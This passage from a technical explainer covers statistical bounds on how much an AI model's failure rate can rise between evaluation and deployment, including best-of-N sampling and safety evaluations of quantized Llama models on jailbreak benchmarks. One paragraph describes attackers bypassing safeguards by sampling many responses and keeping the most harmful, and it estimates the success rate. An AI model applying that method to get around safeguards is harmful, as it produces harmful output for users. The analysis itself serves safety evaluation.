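$$E_\gamma(P\|Q) = \sup_A\,[P(A)-\gamma Q(A)] = \sum_z \max\{0,\;p(z)-\gamma q(z)\}.$$

The best event consists of all the cases whose ratio exceeds γ. For a loss between 0 and 1,

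$$R_P - \gamma R_Q = \sum_z \big(p(z)-\gamma q(z)\big)\,\ell(z) \le E_\gamma(P\|Q),$$

because the sum is largest when ℓ is 1 on the positive terms and 0 on the negative ones. So for every γ,

$$R_P \le \gamma R_Q + E_\gamma(P\|Q).$$

When γ = 1, E_γ is the largest difference in the probability of any event, which is TV, and the inequality becomes the additive bound. E_γ is 0 when no event is more than γ times as probable in deployment as in evaluation. The smallest such γ is B, the largest likelihood ratio, and setting γ = B gives the factor bound. Values of γ between 1 and B give bounds that multiply the evaluation risk by γ and add E_γ. The table shows a few for the three-category example.

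| γ | E_γ | Bound at R_Q = 0.001 | Bound at R_Q = 0.01 | Bound at R_Q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 1.241 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.04 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 4 (factor) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

As a function of R_Q, each bound is a straight line with slope γ that lies on or above g and touches it somewhere. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that the lowest of these lines at each point is g itself:

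$$g(a) = \min_{\gamma\ge0}\,[\gamma a + E_\gamma(P\|Q)].$$

The best γ is the ratio of the last cases on which the worst model fails. This ratio is 4 when R_Q = 0.001 and 1.241 when R_Q = 0.2. E_γ is the largest value of g(a) − γa, so TV, the case γ = 1, is the greatest height of the curve above the diagonal. In the example, the curve reaches this height only at R_Q = 0.30, so the additive bound is exact only there.

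KL divergence fits into the same picture, but less tightly. Mullhaupt and Peng consider any *f-divergence*, which averages a convex function f of the likelihood ratio over Q, and prove that

$$R_Q\,f\!\left(\frac{R_P}{R_Q}\right) + (1-R_Q)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-R_P}{1-R_Q}\right) \le D_f(P\|Q).$$

Choosing f(t) = t ln t makes the left side kl(R_P, R_Q) and gives the inverted KL bound. Choosing f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared bound, R_P ≤ R_Q + √(χ²·R_Q(1 − R_Q)). Choosing f(t) = max{0, t − γ} gives the straight lines above. Together, these lines recover g, so no other choice of f can improve on them.

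The KL bound is looser because pairs of distributions with the same KL divergence can have very different curves. The two coins that illustrated Pinsker's inequality have the same KL divergence as the three-category example, 0.041, but their largest ratio is only 1.33. At R_Q = 0.001, the exact limit is 0.0013 for the coins and 0.004 for the three categories. The KL bound is 0.020 because it must hold for every pair of distributions with that divergence.

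### A factor that may fail on a small share of cases

Bounds with both a factor and an added term are standard in differential privacy. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, whenever two data sets differ in one person's record, its output distributions P and Q on them satisfy P(A) ≤ e^ε Q(A) + δ for every event A. This is the condition E_γ ≤ δ with γ = e^ε.

Steinke (2022) explains in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* why privacy researchers added δ. A limit on the ratio alone can depend entirely on outputs that almost never occur. In his example, an algorithm adds random noise to each of the k statistics it releases, and the ratio reaches its maximum only if all k noise terms are positive, which has probability 2^(−k). Total variation and KL divergence, by contrast, are not sensitive enough to unlikely but harmful events. With two parameters,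 researchers can keep δ tiny, say one in a million, while allowing ε to be about 1, a factor of 2.7.

The same reasoning helps with the earlier prompt type that makes up 0.0001 of deployment and has a ratio of 1,000. If no other prompt has a ratio above 4, then E_4 is just under 0.0001. At R_Q = 0.001, the limit on R_P is therefore about 0.0041, about the same as when the evaluation omits the type.

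The mixed bound requires far fewer tests than the factor bound. To support a deployment failure rate of at most 0.001 with the factor bound, an evaluator would need 3 million tests without a failure. The mixed bound allots 0.0001 of that 0.001 to the rare type, which leaves 0.0009 for 4R_Q, and 13,300 tests without a failure are enough to support a value below that.

An evaluator can choose δ first and then look for the smallest factor that goes with it. Both *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) and *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) express the result as a relaxed max-divergence:

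$$D_\infty^{\delta}(P\|Q) = \ln \min\{\gamma : E_\gamma(P\|Q)\le\delta\}.$$

In the three-category example, D_∞ is ln 4, but allowing δ = 0.01 lowers it to ln 3 and δ = 0.02 lowers it to ln 2.

δ is at most the probability of drawing a deployment case whose ratio exceeds the factor γ, and it can be smaller. When γ is 2, the cases with a higher ratio are the whole third category, which makes up 0.04 of deployment. But δ is only 0.02, because doubling the category's evaluation share already accounts for half of its deployment share. An evaluator who knows only that the ratio stays below γ outside a set with a known deployment probability can still use that probability as δ in γR_Q + δ. The bound remains valid but may be looser.

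One pair (γ, δ) is much less informative than the full curve. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* gives a formula for converting between factors when the pair holds with P and Q in either order. For γ = 2 and δ = 0.02, the formula gives an upper bound on TV of (2 − 1 + 2 × 0.02)/(2 + 1) ≈ 0.35, but the true value is 0.10. It is therefore better to calculate E_γ for several factors and report all the values.

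### Best-of-N sampling

The procedure described earlier, returning the highest-scoring of N responses, is called *best-of-N sampling*. Developers use it to improve responses without retraining the model. It is one of the few cases where the whole curve has a simple formula.

Let Q be the distribution of single responses and P the distribution of returned responses, and suppose that no two responses have the same score. Let u be the share of the model's single responses that score lower than y. The system returns y if one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower, so

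$$\frac{dP}{dQ}(y) = N\,u^{N-1}.$$

The ratio rises with the score and never exceeds N. The worst case is therefore a model whose failures are the top-scoring fraction a of its responses. The system then returns a failure unless all N draws land outside that fraction, which has probability (1 − a)^N. Hence Kulynych and Asoodeh's exact bound:

$$R_P \le 1-(1-R_Q)^N.$$

The right side is the probability that at least one of N independent draws fails. The returned response can fail only if at least one draw fails, so the bound still holds when scores tie, although it may be loose. Because the curve is concave, the bound also holds for risks averaged over many prompts. It is also loose when failures are concentrated on certain prompts. A model that always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest has a failure rate of 0.1 for every N, but the bound at N = 10 is 0.65.

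The bound matters for misuse as well as for poor reward models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions that some researchers use best-of-N to bypass models' safeguards. An attacker who samples ten responses and keeps the most harmful one is, in effect, using a reward model that scores failures highest. If each response to a prompt is harmful with probability 0.01, the attacker succeeds on that prompt 9.6% of the time.

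Analyses of best-of-N usually use its KL divergence from the original model. The standard formula for this divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.40 nats at N = 10. The table compares the resulting bounds with the exact one. Its additive bound uses a total variation distance of 0.697, calculated with Mroueh and Nitsure's formula.

| Evaluation risk | Exact limit | Factor bound | Additive bound | Inverted kl | Pinsker |
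|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00996 | 0.010 | 0.698 | 0.290 | 0.838 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.707 | 0.453 | 0.847 |
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.937 |

Kulynych and Asoodeh report that at N = 10 the exact bound is 14 percentage points tighter than the KL-based one at the evaluation risk where the possible increase is largest, and 83 points tighter when the risk is close to 0 or 1. Their comparison uses Pinsker's inequality. Inverting the kl function instead closes much of this gap, but at R_Q = 0.001 the result is still 29 times the exact bound. This is because a divergence of 1.40 nats permits a shift that makes every failure 290 times as common, while best-of-10 can make failures at most 10 times as common. Mroueh and Nitsure also give the chi-squared divergence, (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or about 4.26. At R_Q = 0.001 it gives a bound of 0.066, which is tighter than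 the KL bound but looser than multiplying the evaluation risk by 10.

The standard KL formula gives only an upper limit on the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues used a model with two equally likely outputs to disprove the common claim that the formula is exact. For this model, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The difference is negligible for long responses. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula overstates the divergence at N = 10 by at most 0.0002 nats. Using the true value would therefore still leave the KL bound too loose for typical chat responses.

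The lower side of the curve limits how much best-of-N can help. Since 1 − g(1 − a) = a^N, the deployment risk is at least R_Q^N, the probability that all N draws fail. With a perfect reward model and failures that occur independently at a rate of 0.1 on every prompt, two draws reduce the failure rate to 0.01.

### Calculating the curve for a change in serving software

For most pairs of distributions there is no formula, but if an evaluator can calculate the ratio for any given case, samples from Q are enough to estimate the curve. Kulynych and Asoodeh's algorithm works as follows:

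1. Draw n cases from Q and calculate the likelihood ratio of each.
2. Sort the ratios from highest to lowest.
3. For each k, plot the point whose horizontal coordinate is k/n and whose vertical coordinate is the sum of the k highest ratios, divided by n.
4. Rescale the heights so that the curve ends at 1, and join the points with straight lines.

With 3,000 draws from the three-category example, about 30 of the ratios equal 4. The thirtieth point on the estimated curve is then (30/3,000, 30 × 4/3,000) = (0.01, 0.04), which matches the exact curve. The algorithm doesn't use losses, so one estimated curve applies to any loss function with values between 0 and 1.

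Kulynych and Asoodeh used this limit to examine how much a model's safety behaviour could change when a developer moves it to different serving software. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Q was the distribution of its responses when run at 16-bit precision in the Hugging Face transformers library. The three deployment versions all ran on vLLM, a faster inference engine. They were the ordinary model, a version compressed to 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), and one compressed to 4-bit integers (INT4).

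The test prompts were 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, 200 from StrongREJECT and all 100 from JailbreakBench. The loss was 1 if Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that the model had complied. The prompts stayed the same, so their probabilities cancelled and the ratio depended only on the responses. To calculate it, the researchers generated responses of up to 512 tokens with the original version, ran each response through the deployed version to get the probability of every token, and multiplied the token ratios. They then calculated an interval for the deployed version's compliance rate and compared it with the rate they measured.

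The intervals were fairly narrow for the plain move to vLLM, staying within 5 percentage points of the original compliance rate on StrongREJECT. They were wide for the two compressed versions. But the INT4 version's measured rate on HarmBench was almost at the bottom of its interval, so a pessimistic method alone does not explain the width. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest treating a wide interval as a signal to repeat the safety evaluation.

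These intervals are estimates and not guarantees. The researchers prove that if no ratio exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated curve is nowhere further from g than a constant times

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here δ is the chance of error. The proof gives a constant of √2. With B = 4, 200 samples and 95% confidence, the possible error is 0.77, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1.2 million samples. The guarantee covers the worst case over the entire curve, so the actual error may be far smaller, but the experiment reports no error bars to show whether it is. For rare failures, an evaluator who knows B may do better with the factor bound, which needs no estimated curve.

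B was also unknown in the experiment. The researchers clipped the logarithm of each ratio to between −50 and 50, which still permits ratios of 5 × 10²¹. If the ratio has no useful maximum, an evaluator can cut it off at a chosen level B. The error then gains a second term, E_Q[(w − B)₊], the average amount by which the ratio exceeds the cut-off. This term equals the hockey-stick divergence E_B if Q covers everything in P. A higher cut-off shrinks the term but increases the sampling error, and the sample may contain none of the cases that make the term large. An average ratio well below 1 before the rescaling is a warning sign, because the true average under Q is 1.

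### When the curve is worth calculating

An evaluator who has the ratio and the loss for the same test cases can estimate R_P directly by reweighting the losses, without any worst-case assumption. The curve is useful when that isn't possible, for example when a developer knows only the average score from an outside audit or wants a limit that covers harms nobody has scored yet. The curve also helps when a model passes every test, because reweighting then gives an estimate of zero whatever the ratios are, while g(3/n) is still a valid 95% upper limit.

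Both uses require the ratio. The developer can calculate the probability of any response when it runs two versions of a model or wraps a known model in a procedure such as best-of-N. But nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a particular prompt. The vLLM experiment avoided this problem by keeping the prompts fixed, so its intervals do not account for changes in what users ask.

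The curve's advantage over an additive bound also depends on the limits of the loss. If a loss cannot go below 0 and its evaluation average is 0.001, it must be close to 0 almost everywhere, which restricts where the harm can be. Some families of losses have no lower limit. One example is the family of *Lipschitz* losses, which differ between two cases by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Adding a constant to a Lipschitz loss gives another Lipschitz loss, which can have any evaluation average but has the same gap between its averages under P and Q, so the evaluation average gives no information about the size of the gap. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that for any family with this property, the best possible bound is at least R_Q + D, where D is the largest gap within the family.

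For Lipschitz losses, D is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, so bounds based on that distance stay additive. A Wasserstein distance alone cannot replace the likelihood ratio when the loss is only known to lie between 0 and 1. Mullhaupt and Peng give the example of two normal distributions with the same spread and means 2 units apart. The order-2 Wasserstein distance between them is 2 whatever the spread. If the spread is tiny, a test can distinguish them almost perfectly, and a model could pass nearly every evaluation case and fail nearly every deployment case. If the spread is huge, the two distributions are almost the same and g lies close to the diagonal.

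## Whether the divergence can be estimated from samples

Every bound so far needs a limit on how much P and Q differ. The evaluator knows the probabilities of a model's responses but not those of users' prompts, so has only two samples to work from, say 3,000 evaluation prompts and 3,000 deployment prompts. The evaluator can use these samples to prove that the distributions differ by at least a certain amount, but needs further assumptions to prove that the difference is small.

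### A lower limit from a classifier

Total variation is the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) over all events A, so the gap for any single event is a lower limit on it. A classifier trained to tell deployment cases from evaluation cases supplies such an event, namely the cases it labels "deployment". Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, write the limit in terms of the classifier's accuracy on each distribution:

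$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge \text{accuracy on deployment cases} + \text{accuracy on evaluation cases} - 1.$$

In the three-category example, the best classifier labels the second and third categories "deployment". It correctly labels 40% of deployment cases and 70% of evaluation cases, which gives the true distance, 0.40 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.10. With real samples, Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error.

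A poor classifier gives a lower limit on TV that is valid but too low. In one of Michel and Näf's simulations, each case has 12 normally distributed measurements, and the two distributions are the same except that 1% of cases in one have two measurements shifted by three standard deviations. The true TV is about 0.0097. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and tested it on 10,000 cases from each distribution. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, its accuracies on the two distributions added up to slightly less than 1, so the lower limit was zero. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 cases from the shifted distribution and 13 from the other. That gives a lower limit of about 0.006, or 0.0047 after a 95% margin for sampling error if the cutoff was fixed in advance.

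Based on the same counts, the largest likelihood ratio appears to be at least about 75/13 ≈ 5.8. The true ratio grows without bound as the two shifted measurements increase, so the max-divergence is infinite even though TV is below 0.01.

A classifier that performs no better than chance doesn't prove that two distributions are similar. Its error rate gives only a lower limit on their total variation distance (TV). *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that this limit falls short of the true TV by twice the classifier's excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the best possible one. The paper suggests that the distributions can be considered similar if no classifier gives a large lower limit, but this would be a proof only if the evaluator knew the best possible error rate, which is equivalent to knowing TV.

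Statisticians know this asymmetry from other problems. Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* explains that data can support the claim that a distribution has at least three peaks, but cannot rule out further peaks too small to appear in the sample.

### No assumption-free upper limit on total variation

Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that better classifiers cannot solve the problem. Any procedure that computes a 95% upper limit on TV from two samples, and is valid for every pair of distributions, must return 1 at least 95% of the time when the distributions are continuous. This holds even if the distributions are identical and the samples are huge.

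A similar argument applies to long prompts, which are discrete but rarely repeat. Suppose that evaluation and deployment both draw from the same pool of a trillion equally likely prompts. Two samples of 3,000 will almost certainly contain 6,000 different prompts. Now suppose that a random half of the pool supplies evaluation and the other half supplies deployment. TV is then 1, but the samples still look like 6,000 different prompts picked at random from the whole pool. A valid procedure must return 1 at least 95% of the time in the second case, so it must do so about as often in the first, where the true TV is 0.

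Estimating total variation (TV) distance is feasible when there are few possible categories. Hore and Barber cite results that estimating TV over K categories takes many more than K/ln K samples from each distribution, while distinguishing a TV of zero from a fixed positive value takes on the order of K^(2/3). Ignoring constants, these figures are about 72,000 and 10,000 for a million categories.

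Hore and Barber address this by adding the same random noise to both distributions before comparing them. For numerical data, such as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a prompt), they obtain upper limits on this blurred TV without assumptions about P and Q. Blurring never increases TV, so an upper limit on the blurred TV doesn't limit the original distance. It does limit the gap in risk if small changes to an input hardly affect the loss. For example, if blurring changes the expected loss at every input by at most 0.01, the gap is at most the blurred TV plus 0.02.

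### Choosing the closer of two evaluation distributions

An evaluator might settle for the easier task of choosing whichever of two evaluation distributions is closer to the deployment distribution. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem of this form. It compares two generative models with a true distribution, where the models' probabilities are known but the true distribution is known only through samples. In the notation used here, P can be the true distribution and Q₁ and Q₂ the two models.

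Let f(Q) be some measure of the difference between Q and P. Aiyer and colleagues call it *c-weakly evaluable* if, for any ε and δ, some procedure chooses between the candidates so that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$f(Q_{\text{chosen}}) \le c\,f(Q_{\text{other}}) + \varepsilon.$$

The number of samples may depend on c, ε and δ, but not on the distributions. If this is possible with c = 1, the measure is *strongly evaluable*. Any measure that can be estimated from samples to within any chosen error is strongly evaluable, because the procedure can compare the two estimates.

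Their positive results concern the largest gap in probability over a given class of events. These results depend on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its events can divide into two groups in every possible way. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the gap can be estimated with on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples. If it is infinite, the smallest possible value of c is 3.

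Total variation (TV) distance is defined over the class of all events, which has infinite VC dimension when there are infinitely many possible prompts. If the better of the two evaluation distributions is at a TV distance of 0.10 from deployment, the one the selection procedure chooses is within 0.30 + ε of deployment. The procedure doesn't estimate either distance, so it doesn't provide the value required for the additive bound.

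For KL divergence and Rényi divergences of every order above 1, Aiyer and colleagues prove that no value of c works. Their proof uses a pair of distributions like this one:

| Prompt | Probability under Q₁ | Probability under Q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Common | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Rare prompt 1 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Rare prompt 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

Suppose P is identical to either Q₁ or Q₂. Its order-2 Rényi divergence is zero from that candidate and ln 101 ≈ 4.6 from the other. But 99.7% of samples of 3,000 prompts contain only the common prompt, and in those cases the evaluator has to guess which candidate is P. A larger sample would help with this pair, but for any fixed sample size, the same problem arises if the rare prompts are made rarer and their probability ratio larger.

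KL divergence requires a far more extreme example. With the probabilities in the table, it is only about 0.00002, and it would reach 2 only if the ratio rose from 10⁸ to about e^2,000,000. The negative result for KL therefore matters less to an evaluator who can rule out such ratios on other grounds.

Aiyer and colleagues also prove that the share of deployment cases whose ratio is at least some threshold N is not weakly evaluable, even though this share doesn't depend on how far ratios exceed N. In the three-category example, 4% of deployment cases have a ratio of at least 4. If the third category's deployment share were 0.0399 instead of 0.04, that figure would be zero, and no realistic sample could reveal the difference. The share becomes evaluable if every possible case has a known minimum probability and no ratio is close to the threshold.

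### Certifying a limit on max-divergence

Aiyer and colleagues' theorem is about ranking two candidates and covers Rényi divergences of finite order. The factor bound instead requires an upper limit on D_∞ for a single pair, P and Q. The theorem doesn't directly cover this case, but the rare-prompt argument still applies.

Suppose that P and Q are identical, and let P′ be almost the same as P, except that it gives an extra one-in-a-million probability to a prompt that has probability q₀ under Q. Samples of 3,000 prompts from P and P′ can be paired so that they differ at most 0.3% of the time. A 95% upper limit on the divergence that is valid for P′ must be ln(10⁻⁶/q₀) or higher in at least 95% of samples from P′, and therefore in at least 94.7% of samples from P. Since q₀ can be as small as we like, a procedure that is valid for every pair of distributions cannot guarantee a useful limit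 even when there is no shift.

Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, prove a similar result for two unknown distributions. They asked whether users can check a company's privacy claims by sampling its software's outputs. Without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm can estimate their largest log-ratio, however low the required precision and confidence. This holds even if the number of samples isn't fixed in advance.

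The divergence is easier to estimate if no outcome is too rare. Gorla and colleagues give a working method for sufficiently smooth densities on an interval. It divides the interval into small bins and takes the largest log-ratio between the two samples' counts in any bin. The smoothness condition keeps both densities above a positive minimum, so large enough samples will have points in every bin.

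Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, study a finite list of K outcomes, each with probability at least β. They assume that the tester has samples and a possibly false description of the distributions. Verifying a limit on max-divergence to within α takes at least on the order of 1/(βα²) samples, and on the order of ln K/(α²β²) are enough. In the three-category example, β is 0.01, so for α = 0.1 these bounds are about 10,000 and 1.1 million samples, ignoring constant factors. If some individual prompts have a probability of one in a billion, the lower bound for the same α rises to about 100 billion samples.

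A factor is easier to verify if it is allowed to fail by a small amount δ, which amounts to a bound on the hockey-stick divergence. Gilbert and McMillan show that samples alone are then enough. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories, K, which is practical for a few hundred categories but not for individual prompts.

### Comparing category frequencies

To get an upper bound from samples, the evaluator has to restrict the patterns of failure that the bound must cover. A simple way is to sort all cases into m fixed categories and assume that the model's failure rate is nearly constant within each.

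Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use this method for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. They want to adopt a change only if it improves performance in deployment, but they test it on a different distribution of tasks. Their estimate needs only the category frequencies p̂ᵢ in a sample of n_P deployment tasks and q̂ᵢ in a sample of n_Q evaluation tasks. Nobody has to score the deployment tasks. The estimate is

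$$\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_m = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\hat p_i-\hat q_i|,$$

and with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

$$\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n_P}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_P}}\right)+\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n_Q}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_Q}}\right).$$

The terms with m limit the average error of the frequencies, and the other terms allow for an unlucky sample. If the expected loss varies by at most ζ within any category, then

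$$|R_P-R_Q| \le \mathrm{TV}_m + \zeta,$$

where TV_m is the true distance between the category shares. To prove this, replace the loss in each category by its lowest value there. The average of these lowest values changes by at most TV_m between the distributions. What remains of the loss is between 0 and ζ, so its average changes by at most ζ.

In the three-category example, ζ is zero by construction. With 3,000 cases from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the error term is 0.081. If the sample frequencies match the true shares, the upper limit on TV is 0.181. Increasing both samples to 300,000 lowers it to 0.108. After 3,000 clean tests, the additive bound with the smaller samples is 0.001 + 0.181 = 0.182, with 90% confidence overall. Cai and colleagues have to subtract the discrepancy from the measured improvement twice, once for the old agent and once for the new one, so with a limit of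 0.181, the measured improvement would have to be more than 0.36 to guarantee any improvement in deployment.

The same counts give a much better bound for rare failures if the evaluator uses them to limit the ratio instead. The third category accounts for about 30 of the 3,000 evaluation cases and 120 of the 3,000 deployment cases. Exact binomial limits that together cover all six category shares with 95% confidence put its evaluation share above 0.0062 and its deployment share below 0.0494. The largest ratio is then at most about 8, and the factor bound is 0.008.

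Both bounds depend on ζ, which can't be determined from the frequencies. Cai and colleagues treat it as a separate assumption. If the developer can tolerate one failure in a thousand, ζ has to be well below 0.001, which is a strong claim about a category as broad as "coding questions". Narrower categories make the claim more plausible but increase the error term. With 10,000 categories, the developer needs a million cases from each distribution to keep the terms that contain m to a total of 0.1.

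### How many cases it takes to notice a shift

Even an evaluator who only wants to detect a shift needs a minimum number of cases. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) derives such a minimum while asking whether anyone can tell from an AI system's outputs that someone has altered it. The argument applies to any two distributions separated by a total variation distance of ε. With N cases, the probability that a test raises an alarm can differ between the two distributions by at most Nε, because a coupling makes each pair of draws differ with probability ε, and the complete samples therefore differ with probability at most Nε.

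Detecting the shift reliably therefore takes at least on the order of 1/ε cases. If a new type of prompt makes up 0.0001 of deployment, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects it at most 35% of the time with 3,000 cases.

Su and colleagues also prove that

$$N = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

cases are enough to tell the distributions apart with an error probability of at most δ. The test counts how often a certain event occurs and compares the frequency with the midpoint of its two possible probabilities. For ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this takes 738 cases. For ε = 0.001, it takes 7.4 million. The tester has to know in advance which event to count and how probable it is under each distribution, so an evaluator with two unknown distributions may need many more.

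The number of deployment cases needed to detect a shift depends on where the shift occurs. If a type of prompt that never occurs in evaluation makes up 0.1% of deployment, 3,000 deployment cases have a 95% chance of including at least one. If a common category instead grows from 50% to 50.1%, the total variation distance is the same, 0.001, but detecting the change takes millions of cases.

### Measuring deployment risk directly

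An evaluator who has 3,000 deployment prompts could run the model on them and score the responses. If none fails, the rule of three gives R_P ≤ 0.001 with 95% confidence. This bound requires no divergence estimate, categories or assumption about ζ, and it is one-eighth of the best bound from the same number of unscored prompts. When scoring is easy, for instance because an automatic grader is accurate enough, there is little reason to estimate the shift instead.

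Estimating the shift can be worthwhile when inputs are plentiful and scoring is slow. Suppose a doctor needs half an hour to judge each response, while a small classifier can sort prompts into categories with very little compute. The developer already has 3,000 scored tests with no failures, and it knows the category shares of the test distribution exactly because it chose them. In the three-category example, sorting 300,000 deployment prompts lowers the limit on the largest ratio to about 4.1 and the limit on R_P to 0.0041.

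Scoring about 730 deployment responses with no failures would give the same limit. For a single deployment, the estimate therefore saves money only because the tests already exist. But if the developer serves 20 customers, each with a different mix of prompts and no ratio above 4.1, direct measurement would take 14,600 scored responses. The original 3,000 tests cover all 20 customers if the failure rate within each category is the same for every customer. Privacy rules may also let the developer count categories automatically but not show customers' conversations to graders.

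Neither method works without prompts from deployment, and before a release the developer has at most the traffic of an earlier model. Both also describe only the period the prompts come from, and the mix of prompts may change later. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, tested this problem on 25 years of stock-index data, which alternate between calm periods and crises. A penalty based on the actual share of crisis periods after training had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the gap between training and deployment performance. An estimate based on the training period alone had no significant correlation with the gap, because one could learn from past data what a crisis looks like but not when the next one would come.

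## Long interactions and high-dimensional inputs

Each case in the three-category example has been a single prompt. If a case is instead a conversation of ten prompts or a coding session of several hundred actions, small differences at each step can add up to a large difference between sessions. The divergence determines how fast they add up, and whether this matters depends on how the harm arises.

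### How the divergences grow

Suppose that a session consists of T independent steps, each drawn from Q in evaluation and from P in deployment. Write Q^T and P^T for the distributions of whole sessions. The likelihood ratio of a session is the product of the ratios of its steps:

$$\frac{dP^T}{dQ^T}(z_1,\dots,z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{dP}{dQ}(z_t).$$

The product is largest when every factor is as large as possible, so the largest ratio for a session is B^T, and the max-divergence is T times that of one step. By the chain rule, the KL divergence is also T times that of one step. Pinsker's inequality then gives

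$$\mathrm{TV}(P^T,Q^T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)},$$

which grows as √T.

For a bound that starts from total variation, couple each step separately, so that the evaluation case and the deployment case agree with probability 1 − TV(P,Q). The two sessions are identical if all T steps agree, which has probability (1 − TV(P,Q))^T. Hence

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^T,Q^T) \le 1-\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big)^T.$$

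*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives the two-step version, in which distances δ₁ and δ₂ combine to at most δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁δ₂.

In real sessions, each step depends on the ones before it. All three bounds still hold if the single-step limit applies after every possible history. The coupling, for instance, keeps the two sessions identical until their first disagreement, and the chance that this disagreement occurs at any given step is at most that limit.

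The single-step TV does not determine the TV between sessions of T steps. Kontorovich proves that the session TV is at least about 0.18 × √T × TV (while √T × TV is below 1) and at most T × TV, where TV is the single-step value, and that no formula based on the single-step distances can close this gap. For example, when T = 100 and the single-step TV is 0.01, the session TV is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 if deployment adds a new type of prompt with probability 0.01 at each step. If instead a common type grows from 49.5% to 50.5% of prompts, the session TV is at most 0.10.

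Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers both patterns. For each step, let u = (p − q)/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities of the case under P and Q. Up to a constant factor,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^T,Q^T) \approx \min\Big\{1,\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{u_1^2+\dots+u_T^2}\Big\},$$

where each case comes from P or Q with equal probability. Rare cases with u near 1 make the average grow in proportion to T, while small values of u spread over common cases make it grow as √T. Since the theorem doesn't specify the constant, the formula describes the growth but doesn't supply a numerical guarantee.

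### Ten prompts from the three-category example

If a session consists of ten independent prompts from the three-category example, the largest likelihood ratio is 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million. The additive term is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 using total variation, and √(0.408/2) ≈ 0.45 using KL(P‖Q) and Pinsker's inequality. KL therefore gives the tighter bound here, although it gives the looser one for a single prompt. The switch happens at three prompts, because the KL term grows as √T in the number of prompts T, while the total variation term grows almost linearly at first.

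The true TV distance is 0.32, which is smaller than either figure. Avital and colleagues point out that when draws are independent, only the number of cases in each category matters, not their order. Ten prompts in three categories have 66 possible sets of counts, and summing the differences over these gives the distance.

The next table compares the bounds when R_Q, now the share of sessions that fail, is 0.001. The exact limit comes from sorting the same 66 combinations by likelihood ratio and assuming the model fails first on those with the highest ratios.

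| Bound | One prompt | Ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| Factor | 0.004 | 1 (vacuous) |
| Order-2 Rényi, averages subtracted | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| Inverted kl | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| Pinsker | 0.144 | 0.453 |
| Additive, from single-step TV | 0.101 | 0.652 |

The factor bound fails because only sessions with ten third-category prompts reach a ratio of 1.05 million. These make up one in 10²⁰ evaluation sessions, so they cannot account for a failure rate of 0.001. An evaluator would need more than 3 billion sessions without a failure to bring the factor bound below 0.001.

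At T = 50 prompts, Pinsker's bound is vacuous and the additive term from total variation is 0.995. Using the reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), is slightly better. It gives a term of 0.40 at T = 10 and becomes vacuous at T = 64. Inverting the kl function still gives a bound of 0.39 at T = 50.

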